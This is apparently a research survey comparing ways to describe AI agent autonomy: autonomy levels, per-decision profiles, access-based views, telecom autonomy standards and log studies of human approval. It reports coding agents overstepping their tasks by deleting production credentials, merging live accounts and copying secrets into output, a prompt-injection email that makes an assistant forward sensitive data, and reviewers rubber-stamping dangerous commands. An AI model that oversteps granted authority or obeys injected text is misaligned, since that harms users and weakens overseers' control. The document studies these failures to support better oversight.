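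Bosch and colleagues now describe an organisation on eight dimensions, such as the scope of its agents' authority and its methods of assurance, and they advise against adding the dimensions into one score. Two of them had earlier proposed a maturity model with five levels on a single axis, but after the interviews the group decided that one axis hid more than it showed.

Bosch and colleagues still rate scope of authority on a five-level scale, and they place the driver-assistance team at level 2. That number doesn't capture the difference between architecture, components and modules that the interview had brought out. Interviews can establish how companies divide authority, or at least how senior staff describe it, but not whether companies that divide it more carefully have fewer incidents. Bosch and colleagues offer, as a hypothesis for others to test, that problems arise when authority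 exceeds what assurance, data controls, containment and human oversight can support.

### Where harm enters

People who prefer a list of decisions argue that harm comes from a particular decision in a workflow. In the shop, a wrong diagnosis wastes a week while customers keep getting duplicate accounts. A wrong merge destroys someone's order history. Accepting the work carelessly lets either mistake reach customers. A backup before the merge would guard against losing the order history, but a second opinion on the diagnosis would help little if the fault was in the merge command.

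A forecast can follow the same lines. Over a month, the expected loss from an agent's decisions is roughly a sum over the decision points it controls:

expected loss = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *n<sub>i</sub>* × *e<sub>i</sub>* × *m<sub>i</sub>* × *c<sub>i</sub>*

Here *n* is how many times the agent makes that kind of decision, *e* is the share it gets wrong, *m* is the share of wrong decisions that nobody catches in time, and *c* is the average cost of each uncaught one. As an invented example, if agent B merges 200 pairs of accounts a month, gets 1% wrong, and half of those go uncaught at a cost of $300 each, its expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = $300. If agent A makes ten diagnoses, gets 20% wrong, and the person who makes the change misses a quarter of those at a cost of $200 each, its expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 200 = $100. If backups can undo nine in ten of B's uncaught mistakes,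 B's expected loss falls to $30 and A's stays at $100. B then has the lower expected loss, although neither agent's discretion has changed.

The sum also shows how much a profile leaves out. An entry of 1 suggests that a person may catch some mistakes, but a profile doesn't record how often mistakes happen or how much damage they do. The error rate depends heavily on the model, and the damage depends partly on what the agent's credentials let it access.

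It can also be hard to say which decision led to the harm. Suppose the person in the shop wrongly decides that two accounts with the same surname and address belong to one customer, and agent B merges them as told. The data is lost at the merge, but the mistake came earlier. An investigator might reasonably blame the choice of fix, the missing backup or the acceptance of the result, and a safeguard at any of the three might have prevented the loss. A researcher who wants to count incidents by decision point has to settle which decision was to blame, though a deployer can use the information without doing so.

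### Approval checkpoints

Governments have begun to recommend safeguards at particular decisions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does so in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which advises companies to define checkpoints at which a person must approve what an agent is about to do. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
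- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

A company can list the first two kinds before the agent starts work. The third needs a monitor that detects unusual behavior by the agent. IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, and advises companies to audit whether approvers are still paying attention. This seems wise, given how rarely Claude Code users refuse individual actions.

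IMDA still uses levels. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, and treats the agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how likely an error is. Whether the agent can reverse its actions is a separate factor, which affects how much harm an error does. A company can therefore use the level to assess the agent in general, while its engineers use the checkpoints to decide where to stop the agent and ask.

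An updated version from May 2026 added case studies, some of which appear in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The company rates each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human oversight is practical. The agent resets passwords by itself, and people audit those resets every two weeks. For requests of moderate severity, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but needs approval to act. It is not allowed to act at all on requests to change someone's permissions.

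In a decision profile, the middle group has a 2 for diagnosing and a 1 for choosing the action. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would misdescribe at least two of the three groups. Someone who favours levels could fairly answer that Dayos still uses them, one for each type of request. A security team might do much the same with a table of workflows, letting an agent lock a suspicious login for an hour but not close the account.

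Tencent sets its checkpoints by kind of action. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs approval by default to edit files, run shell commands, make network requests or use external tools, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. A person must also approve any command that automatic monitoring flags as suspicious, even one that was approved in advance. These cases show that companies can require approval at chosen points without stopping the agent at every step. They include no incident rates, so they can't show how much harm the checkpoints prevent.

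### Long, local and hard to compare

One objection is that a list of decisions takes longer to write than a level and may describe only the workplace it came from. Although Jamieson and Skraaning want to abandon levels, they raise a version of this objection. If researchers replaced the single hierarchy with several, one for each stage or function, and let each vary with circumstances, they could end up with descriptions of many unique cases and no general predictions that a designer could use. Bosch and colleagues think single hierarchies have survived decades of criticism largely because executives find them easier to follow.

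Some entries are also less definite than they look, because, as Tan concedes, the line between settings and code is a convention. A threshold is a level 3 choice if it is in a configuration file but a level 2 choice if it is written into the program. An engineer could move it from one to the other and change the record without changing what the system does.

One reply is that the list can be short. A deployer doesn't have to record every choice an agent might make, only the kinds where mistakes would be serious or permanent, and Dayos uses only three groups. A common list also makes comparison possible. The four stages were general enough for a later meta-analysis to pool experiments on different tasks. With the seven decision points in order, agent A's profile is 0-2-2-2-0-0-0 and agent B's is 0-0-0-0-2-2-2. These profiles would fit in a spreadsheet column as easily as a level does.

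Anyone who needs a single number can calculate one from the profile using any rule, but nobody can recover the profile from that number. Adding up the entries, for instance, gives both agents a 6 even though their profiles differ. A company that records profiles can still report a level to its board and give its engineers the detail they need to place safeguards.

That addresses the complaint about length better than the one about comparison. Like levels, profiles are hard to compare across different kinds of work, because two companies with identical profiles may run very different risks. Most of the 2,187 possible profiles would also have too few incidents to analyze, so researchers would probably have to test each of the seven entries separately, across many agents.

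## The case that access and model behaviour matter more than either

Suppose two online shops use agent B with the same autonomy level and decision profile. In one shop, B's database account can change only a test copy. In the other, it can delete any table in the live database, including the backups. Neither measure reflects this difference, because both record only what the deployer gave the agent to decide. On a third view, incidents depend mainly on what the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo what it does there, and whether the model keeps to its limits.

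### Autonomy and agency as two axes

Feng and colleagues noted that an agent can run unsupervised and still have almost no power. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, develop this point into a two-axis chart for public bodies and other regulated organisations. The autonomy axis measures how much a person is involved, using five levels taken from Feng and colleagues. The agency axis measures what the system can perceive and affect, using five levels that Safin and Balta add. A level 1 agent can only reason about text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources. At level 4 the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings.

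Reversibility belongs to the agency axis because it is a property of the action, whoever authorises it. For example, a permanent deletion is still permanent if a manager approved it.

Two of Safin and Balta's example configurations have opposite ratings on the two axes. In the "supertool", a person triggers every step, but the steps include updating official records and sending formal notices. The "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation by itself and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, and it can't alter any official record. They consider both workable. They are much more doubtful about an agent that files contracts by itself, without anyone approving individual actions.

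They also describe safeguards that don't change where decisions are made. "Tool fencing" builds a limit into the tool, so it rejects forbidden requests whatever the model does. "Write staging" holds changes in a provisional record until a person or system commits them. In the shop, staging would work much like the backups, making a bad merge less harmful without changing B's profile.

Reversibility can be hard to rate, though. One of Safin and Balta's worked examples is an agent that sorts a public organisation's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having a person check every email, but as the classifier improved they decided to send only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible, partly because a human recipient can catch a mistake, but IMDA's framework lists sending messages as irreversible. IMDA's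 answer seems better if the document contains someone's medical history.

Safin and Balta don't hold the third view themselves. They think the axes are coupled, so that an agent with more autonomy needs less agency, and they leave empirical tests to later work.

### A composite score

If autonomy and access both matter, a deployer could combine them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do this for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their models ranked by risk. Their score is

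*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the worst harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is tool complexity. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, and *T* is capped at 20. The highest possible *R* is therefore 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, which gets the strictest testing, and those below 15.2 are in Tier 3.

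A trading agent with *I* = 10, *A* = 5 and *T* = 13 scores 30 + 5.2 = 35.2, which is Tier 1. A document indexer with sixty read-only tools, *I* = 2 and *A* = 1 scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, which is Tier 3. The formula caps *T* because simply adding up the tools would rank the indexer near the top.

Access counts for less in the formula than it appears to. Tools can add at most 8 points. If a person approves every action, *R* can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so the agent is in Tier 3 even if its tools execute trades and wire money. No agent with an autonomy rating below 4 can reach Tier 1. Forty tools that read internal data produce the same *T* as four that make irreversible changes. Impact also depends partly on autonomy, because the benchmark for an impact rating of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. Requiring approval can therefore lower the score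 twice, once through autonomy and once through impact. In practice, the score is closer to an autonomy level adjusted for stakes than to a measure of access.

Nobody has tested the score on real incidents. Narayanan and Nagaraj used an invented inventory of 17 agents. In their simulation, they made the trading agent fail a test, and the software correctly blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly. But the blocking rule uses only the map of which agents depend on which, not *R*. They also added artificial drift to synthetic records of the agents' reasoning and showed that a monitor could detect it. Neither exercise tested whether agents with a higher *R* have more incidents.

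### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, treats access and autonomy separately. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a vulnerability that lets a system do damage when its model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused that output. It names three root causes. Excessive functionality means a tool can do more than the job requires. Excessive permissions means the account behind the tool has too many rights. Excessive autonomy means the system takes high-impact actions without independent verification or approval.

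OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the assistant into forwarding sensitive information. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, with a read-only login, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. The first two fixes limit the assistant's access, and only the third changes who decides what is sent. The third would also have worked, provided the user read the message before sending it.

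Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the OWASP list of LLM risks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP checked its ranking against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. A practitioner vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Invicti, a security vendor, names excessive agency as the risk on which the vote and the incident data agreed most clearly.

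That supports taking the category seriously, but the category combines all three causes, so a count of excessive-agency incidents can't show whether permissions did more damage than missing approvals. The counts also depend on how hard teams defend against each kind of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection, in which text fed to a model changes its behaviour, would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP kept it first, explaining that teams defend heavily against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases.

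The most direct figures on access come from Teleport (2026), which commissioned a survey of 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders. Among organisations that gave AI systems more privileges than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what the task required. Teleport calls access the strongest predictor of security outcomes, ahead of the AI's sophistication and the organisation's maturity.

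The gap is large, but there are reasons to discount it. Teleport sells products that control access. The respondents judged their own privileges and incidents, and someone whose agent has just wiped a server is more likely to say that it had too much access. Organisations careful enough to limit privileges are probably careful in other ways too. Teleport says access mattered more than several other factors, but those factors did not include autonomy levels or decision rights. The survey justifies recording access in any study of incidents, but it supports little beyond that.

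### Where excess access comes from

Excess access can arise even when the user has set the right limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that allows sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. In another example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two other agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user gets two items.

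The survey also defines a grant as the part of a user's authority that the user delegates for a task. A plan π needs a set of permissions *A*(π), and it stays within a grant *G* if *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. Two plans can do a task equally well but need very different permissions. A deployer who lets the agent choose a plan, and then supplies whatever permissions it requires, has in effect let the agent choose its own access. This complicates the third view, because access then depends partly on who has discretion over choosing the action.

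### Whether the model keeps to its limits

Good task performance doesn't guarantee that a model will respect limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks that contained traps. One task was to tidy a directory that held the only copy of some production credentials. An agent that deleted this file along with the rubbish completed the task but overstepped its limits.

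One study ran three models in each of four agent frameworks, the software that supplies a model's tools and permission rules. One model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that tends to ask before continuing. The largest gap between two models in the same framework was 15.9 percentage points. Average task completion was between 70% and 75% in all four frameworks.

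This seems to count against the idea that the model matters most, and somewhat supports the idea that it matters where an agent has to stop and ask. But frameworks also differ in their tools and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with five models, attributes 56% of the variation between pairings of framework and model to the framework, 21% to the model and 23% to the particular combination. The worst of its twenty pairings was OpenHands with GLM-5, which overstepped in 57% of runs. The follow-up steered each pairing towards the tasks most likely to make it overstep, so its rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Still, OpenHands had the lowest rates in the earlier study and the worst pairing in the follow-up, so it would be risky to call any framework safe without naming the model. The third view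 is more plausible if "model behaviour" means the behaviour of a model in a particular framework.

### The argument from taken discretion

Agent A's job in the online shop is to diagnose the bug and recommend a fix. Suppose its database login can write to the live data because nobody set up a read-only one. While trying to reproduce the bug, A merges several hundred pairs of accounts.

A's profile had a 0 for carrying out the change, and Reavis would presumably have put A at Level 0. Both descriptions accurately recorded what the maintainer had assigned, but neither indicated that the merge might happen. The expected-loss sum would also have missed it, because the sum covers only the decision points that the agent controls. The warning signs were the write permission and whatever anyone knew about how often that model oversteps. This is the hardest case for both levels and profiles, because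 describing A's assignment more carefully would not have helped.

People who favour profiles can reply that access is potential discretion, which a deployer can map in the same way. A's assigned profile is 0-2-2-2-0-0-0. If its account can write to the database but its other credentials don't let it merge code or close the ticket, its possible profile is 0-2-2-2-2-0-0. The profiles differ at the fifth point, carrying out the change, and a read-only account would remove the difference. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly recommends that benchmarks count unused permissions and the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as what the agent did.

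The reply can also point to the first decision point, where a person sets the goal and limits. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of what the user had authorised from 76 matched tasks in Claude Code, overstepping rose by 12 to 17 points, depending on the model. So a person's vagueness at the first point can affect what the agent decides for itself at later ones. The effect may usually be smaller, since for one model it was 17 points in the matched tasks but under 3 in a more varied set.

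The map of possible discretion also has gaps. An agent with a command shell and an administrator's password would get a 2 almost everywhere, which is accurate but doesn't help compare it with another such agent. A profile also covers only one workflow, while the password may give access to systems outside it, such as payroll. And agents can find access that nobody meant to give them. In one *SNARE* task, the user asked only for a database migration, and all four of the agents shown copied live production credentials from a configuration file into their output. A list of the credentials issued to those agents would not have included these.

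The reply also concedes a good deal, since a wrong merge does the shop the same harm whether or not the maintainer had assigned it. If forecasts need only the possible profile, the assigned profile is useful mainly for deciding afterwards who was at fault.

Someone who favours levels could reply more simply that higher levels leave more room for overreach, because people have fewer chances to refuse an action. The level doesn't identify which decision an agent will take without permission, but it may still indicate how often that will happen. This is plausible where technical controls enforce the level, as Reavis insists they should. It fails for agent A, which met no approval prompt at the merge because nobody expected it to merge anything. It also fails for the autonomous monitor, which has the highest autonomy level but very few means of overreaching. The certificates that Feng and colleagues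 propose would predict overreach better, but the prediction would come from the certifier's test, and the level would only label the result.

### What would separate the three views

Deployers who relax supervision probably also tend to grant wider credentials, so all three views may appear to be right in ordinary records. A more useful test would compare cases where the views predict different results, such as the same model run as a supertool in some offices and as an autonomous monitor in others. For the same amount of use, the monitors should have more incidents if autonomy level is the better guide, and the supertools should have more if access is. A discretion profile would also predict more incidents among the supertools if the damage comes from the decision to carry out an action, so this comparison can provide evidence against levels but can't decide between access and profiles.

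An experiment can test this view by keeping the model and its credentials fixed and moving one decision, for instance by having a person instead of the agent accept the result. If incidents then change in number or kind, a profile of where the agent holds discretion adds information beyond what it has access to. If they hardly change, but fall sharply when the deployer removes a write permission or replaces the model, then access and model behaviour matter more than where the agent holds discretion or how much autonomy it has.

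Incident reports could help even without an experiment, if investigators recorded the agent's assignment at the point where things went wrong and what its credentials allowed there. Frequent damage at points marked 2 would favour profiles over the third view, provided agents didn't spend most of their time at those points. Damage at points marked 0, by agents whose credentials allowed it anyway, would favour the third view. The claim that higher levels bring more overreach should be tested separately, among agents with the same model and credentials. The claim is wrong if those at Level 1 overstep as often as those at Level 4.

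## Whether decision rights can be ranked on one scale

To test whether higher autonomy levels lead to more overreach, researchers must first agree on which of two agents has the higher level. Comparing decision profiles shows which is higher for some pairs of agents, but not for agents A and B in the online shop, partly for arithmetic reasons.

### Dominance

The least controversial rule is to call one profile more autonomous than another only if it is at least as high at every decision point and higher at one or more. This relation is called dominance, though Tan uses that word for the way one decision shapes another. In symbols, profile *p* dominates profile *q* if *p<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *q<sub>i</sub>* at all seven points and *p<sub>j</sub>* > *q<sub>j</sub>* at some point *j*.

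Suppose the maintainer lets agent A carry out its own fix whenever a person approves. A's profile goes from 0-2-2-2-0-0-0 to 0-2-2-2-1-0-0, which dominates the old profile, so it would be hard to argue that A had become less autonomous. But A and B (0-0-0-0-2-2-2) can't be ranked this way, because A is higher at gathering information, diagnosing and choosing the action, while B is higher at carrying it out, accepting the result and stopping.

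Dominance can't rank most pairs of possible profiles, including A and B. The 2,187 possible profiles form 2,187 × 2,186 / 2 = 2,390,391 pairs of different profiles. At a single point, six of the nine combinations of two entries have the first at least as high as the second. Across all seven points, there are therefore 6⁷ = 279,936 ways to pick two profiles with the first at least as high everywhere. In 2,187 of these the two profiles are identical, which leaves 277,749 pairs that dominance can rank, or about 12% of all pairs. The share may differ among agents in use, because deployers don't pick profiles at random.

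### Totals and weights

One way to rank the other 88% is to add up each profile's entries. The total ranges from 0 to 14, so there are only 15 possible totals for 2,187 profiles. A and B both score 6, as do 355 other profiles.

Dominance can't rank any two of those 357 profiles, because a profile that was at least as high as another at every decision point and higher at one or more would also have a higher total. Two agents with the same total aren't necessarily equally autonomous, since their differences cancel out only if every decision point counts the same. Using totals also assumes that moving from 0 to 1 at a decision point matters as much as moving from 1 to 2.

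A deployer who thinks some decisions matter more can give each point a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and calculate *S* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i</sub>*. The choice of weights then determines which agent ranks higher:

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Every point counts once | 6 | 6 |
| Diagnosing counts three times, the rest once | 10 | 6 |
| Carrying out counts three times, the rest once | 6 | 10 |

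If neither of two profiles dominates the other, changing the weights can reverse their order. Each profile is higher than the other at some point in the workflow, so a large enough weight on that point ranks it first. If one profile dominates, every set of positive weights gives the same order. Dominance can't rank A and B, so their order on any scale depends on the weights someone chose.

Incident records could in principle supply weights that aren't arbitrary, but those weights would depend on the workplace. In the earlier invented example, B had the higher expected loss only until the shop had backups. A score fitted before then would afterwards rank the two agents in the wrong order. If someone kept the score up to date, it might still forecast losses well, but it would be a risk estimate for one shop, not a measure of how autonomous the agents are.

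Human-factors researchers met the same limit when they pooled 18 experiments built around the four stages of automation. They found that more automation helped in routine work but hurt when the automation failed. They counted a system as having "more" automation if it had a higher level within the same stage, automated a later stage, or had higher levels across more stages. They conceded that these rules can't rank a system with a higher level at an earlier stage against one with a lower level at a later stage. That would require a scale with meaningful distances between stages and levels, and they had no confidence that anyone could build one. None of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison, so they could still go ahead. Agents A and B would have given them a similar problem, since A covers more stages and B covers a later one.

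### If deployers always automate in the same order

The best defence of levels is that deployers may hand over decisions in a fixed order. The profiles in use might then form a chain, a list in which each profile dominates the one before. In a chain, a level loses no information because it corresponds to exactly one profile. The longest possible chain here has 15 profiles, one for each total.

A fixed order doesn't quite guarantee a chain. Among the 36 profiles that fit a given order, dominance can rank 504 of the 630 pairs, or 80%. It can't rank the rest because deployers also differ in how they use approval. For example, one may give an agent full discretion over the first decision in the order and none over the next, while another requires approval for both. But 80% is far better than 12%, so this reply is strong wherever deployers do follow a fixed order.

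The clearest working example comes from mobile phone networks. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical standards for these networks, has defined levels of network autonomy in a specification published in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024). It sorts the work of managing a network into five categories and states for each level whether people, the telecom system or both do the tasks in each category. "Awareness" means collecting and preparing data about the network. "Intent handling" means turning an operator's targets into detailed instructions and checking whether the network has met them. With 0 for people, 1 for both and 2 for the system alone, the levels look like this:

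| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Five categories with three possible entries each allow 243 different rows. The standard uses six of them, and each row after the first gives the system at least as large a role in every category as the row above it, and a larger role in at least one. The columns, one for each category, run roughly in the order in which the system takes over, which ETSI notes is not the order of the workflow.

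The standard also covers who writes the rules the system follows, which a decision profile leaves out. At level 3, the system can choose and make adjustments, but it follows rules that people wrote. At level 4, it can translate the operator's targets into those rules, within limits that people set. This is close to Tan's distinction between making a decision and being able to change how it gets made. But the entry for "both" is vaguer than a 1 in a profile. The general framework doesn't specify how people and the system share a task, so "both" could mean that a person approves every step or that each does half the work.

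### How engineers assign a network level

ETSI's *5G; Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025), also from 3GPP, describes a three-step evaluation. The evaluator first chooses what to evaluate, such as the software that optimises radio coverage, then matches its workflow to the standard's list of tasks, and finally compares who does each task with the level definitions.

In the example workflow, people do five of the ten tasks. They write the rules, check whether the targets have been met, predict future problems, work out solutions and choose among them. The software follows the rules to collect data, spot coverage problems, sort them by type and find their causes. It also carries out the chosen adjustments by itself. This division of tasks puts the workflow at level 2.

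This method has no formula. ETSI mentions a finer score for separating systems at the same level, but leaves the calculation to the evaluator and recommends against standardising it. The three steps also include no rule for a system that matches none of the rows. Neither agent A nor agent B would match one. A has a 2 for awareness, analysis and decision and a 0 for execution, while B does all of the execution and none of the awareness. A cautious evaluator might assign the highest level for which the agent meets every requirement. Both agents would then be at level 0, even though B merges customer accounts with nobody watching.

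Other network standards do have formulas, which need weights. An April 2025 ETSI report on fixed networks gives a weighted average as one possible method. Each task gets a score *s<sub>i</sub>* from 0 to 5, and the score for the workflow is Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>i</sub>* × *w<sub>i</sub>*, with weights that add up to 1. The network operator sets the weights, perhaps by each task's importance or difficulty. These two criteria could easily conflict in the shop. Weighting by difficulty would favour A, since diagnosis is probably the hardest part of the job, but weighting by importance would favour B, since the merge can do the most damage.

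ETSI (2024) describes a similar sum over five dimensions, such as data collection and participation in decisions, and concedes that subjective factors inevitably affect the scores. It suggests that experts choose the weights, either directly or by comparing the dimensions two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. The second method includes a consistency check, which should flag an expert who rates decisions above data, data above analysis, and analysis above decisions. However, two experts could both pass the check with opposite weights. To combine the phases of a network's life, ETSI also offers a plain average, which avoids subjective weights but can't reflect differences between the phases.

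### Where the order breaks down

There is little evidence from telecoms on how far real systems follow the order. Bain & Company's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks?* reports that telecoms companies gave themselves an average score of 3.9 in their most automated areas, which include energy efficiency and network optimisation, but only 1.9 for managing changes to the network. These are self-assessments, and few companies were scored on network optimisation, but the scores still suggest that a single level for a whole company would hide large differences between its areas. They don't show whether companies automate the tasks inside each workflow in the same order.

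Outside telecoms, some agents are clear exceptions to the 3GPP order, which begins with execution. ExxonMobil's oil-field assistant executes nothing, and Dayos's agent diagnoses moderately severe requests by itself but needs approval to act on them. Both companies withheld execution because a mistake could be serious or hard to reverse. If that reason is common, the exceptions will be concentrated in high-stakes work, where deployers most need an accurate description. A scale could then fit nearly all agents and still misdescribe many of the dangerous ones.

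### Reading an agent's code

Any comparison of levels and profiles also needs a way to measure them on real systems. One way is to read the code without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

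- actions, from conversation only to running any code
- environment, from restricted to open access to the internet and the local machine
- orchestration, meaning how freely the agents in the application interact
- human in the loop, from always consulting the user to never doing so
- observability, from dashboards for users to no logs at all

A few settings show much of this. An AutoGen agent's human input parameter has three values: always, only on termination, and never. Another setting determines whether code runs inside a container, where it can't alter the machine directly. Seven of the ten applications never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code.

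The consensus ratings allow a small test of dominance on real software, though two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern access more than discretion. Neither GPT-Academic nor AutoTx dominates the other. GPT-Academic always consulted the user but could run any code in an open environment, with no limit on how long its agents interacted, while AutoTx never consulted the user but had only preset tools and ran in a container. Of the 45 pairs among the ten applications, 18 can be ranked by dominance, two are ties, and 25 can't be ranked. Without observability, which arguably measures monitoring rather than autonomy, the number that can't be ranked falls to 11. So some real applications can't be ranked against each other, but the problem is much smaller than in the full set of possible profiles.

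Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They tentatively answer that it might depend on what kinds of action require approval first. Measuring autonomy that way would require something closer to a profile than a single scale.

Code also gives little evidence of who makes a decision when an application has several agents. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent consulted a person while the sub-agents doing the work did not. The raters put Dream Team in the highest category for human involvement, which means the least consultation, and GraphRAG in the lowest. The code may contain good reasons for the difference, but a single rating per application doesn't show them.

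### Reading settings and logs

Permission settings are a second source, and they reflect the choices of both the agent's user and its developer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any command that starts with "python", because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Claude Code's old default, in which a person approves each action, did not describe many of these sessions.

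Settings can accurately record what an agent is able to do without recording what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that participants saw agents do more than they had asked while staying within their permissions.

Logs are a more direct record of what happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions, which researchers could follow from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies build on its models, but researchers could see those calls only one at a time.

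Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one in a thousand of these stretches exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls the length of a stretch an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it would look less autonomous even with the same discretion.

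Users also changed how they supervised. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In a decision profile, the agent would gain discretion over carrying out the work while the person took a firmer hold on stopping it. Dominance can't say whether the agent became more autonomous overall. (Experienced users may also have had harder tasks, which need more correction.)

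The researchers had Claude rate the API calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. These scores don't show that autonomy fails to predict harm, because the risk scores are one model's estimates, not counts of incidents, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real. They present the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements.

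About 73% of the calls in the logs appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls involved a person, compared with 67% on the most complex ones.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used logs to build something much closer to a profile. A classifier read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

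Claude seems to take over execution before planning, which gives some support to the fixed order. Claude also took more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions, with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. A supporter of levels could point out that a simple count of actions captured part of what the decision lists showed. But the averages don't show how many sessions reversed this order, with Claude planning and the user executing. The percentages also count choosing a file name the same as choosing to delete a table. To test the order properly, researchers would need to publish how often each combination occurs and treat high-stakes decisions separately.

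### When approval is only nominal

If a decision is scored 1 in a profile because a person must approve it, but that person approves everything, the agent in effect decides, and the entry should be nearer to 2. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, but this doesn't prove that the agent is in effect deciding, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe. To find out, we would need to measure how many of the bad requests people refuse.

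In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A rough correction is to replace the 1 with 2 − *c*, where *c* is the share of bad proposals that the person stops. The entry stays at 1 if the reviewer stops every bad proposal and becomes 2 if the reviewer stops none. For these testers it would be 2 − 0.136 = 1.86, rising to about 1.95 late in a long session. In the expected-loss sum, this means more than four in five of the dangerous commands would have gone uncaught at this step.

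The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so people may do better in real work. People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 requests that overstepped the task, or 40.3%. They refused about 60%, which would make the corrected entry 1.40. The gap between the two experiments can't be attributed to any one cause, because they used different tasks and different kinds of bad request. But it does show that a 1 in a profile can stand for very different amounts of control.

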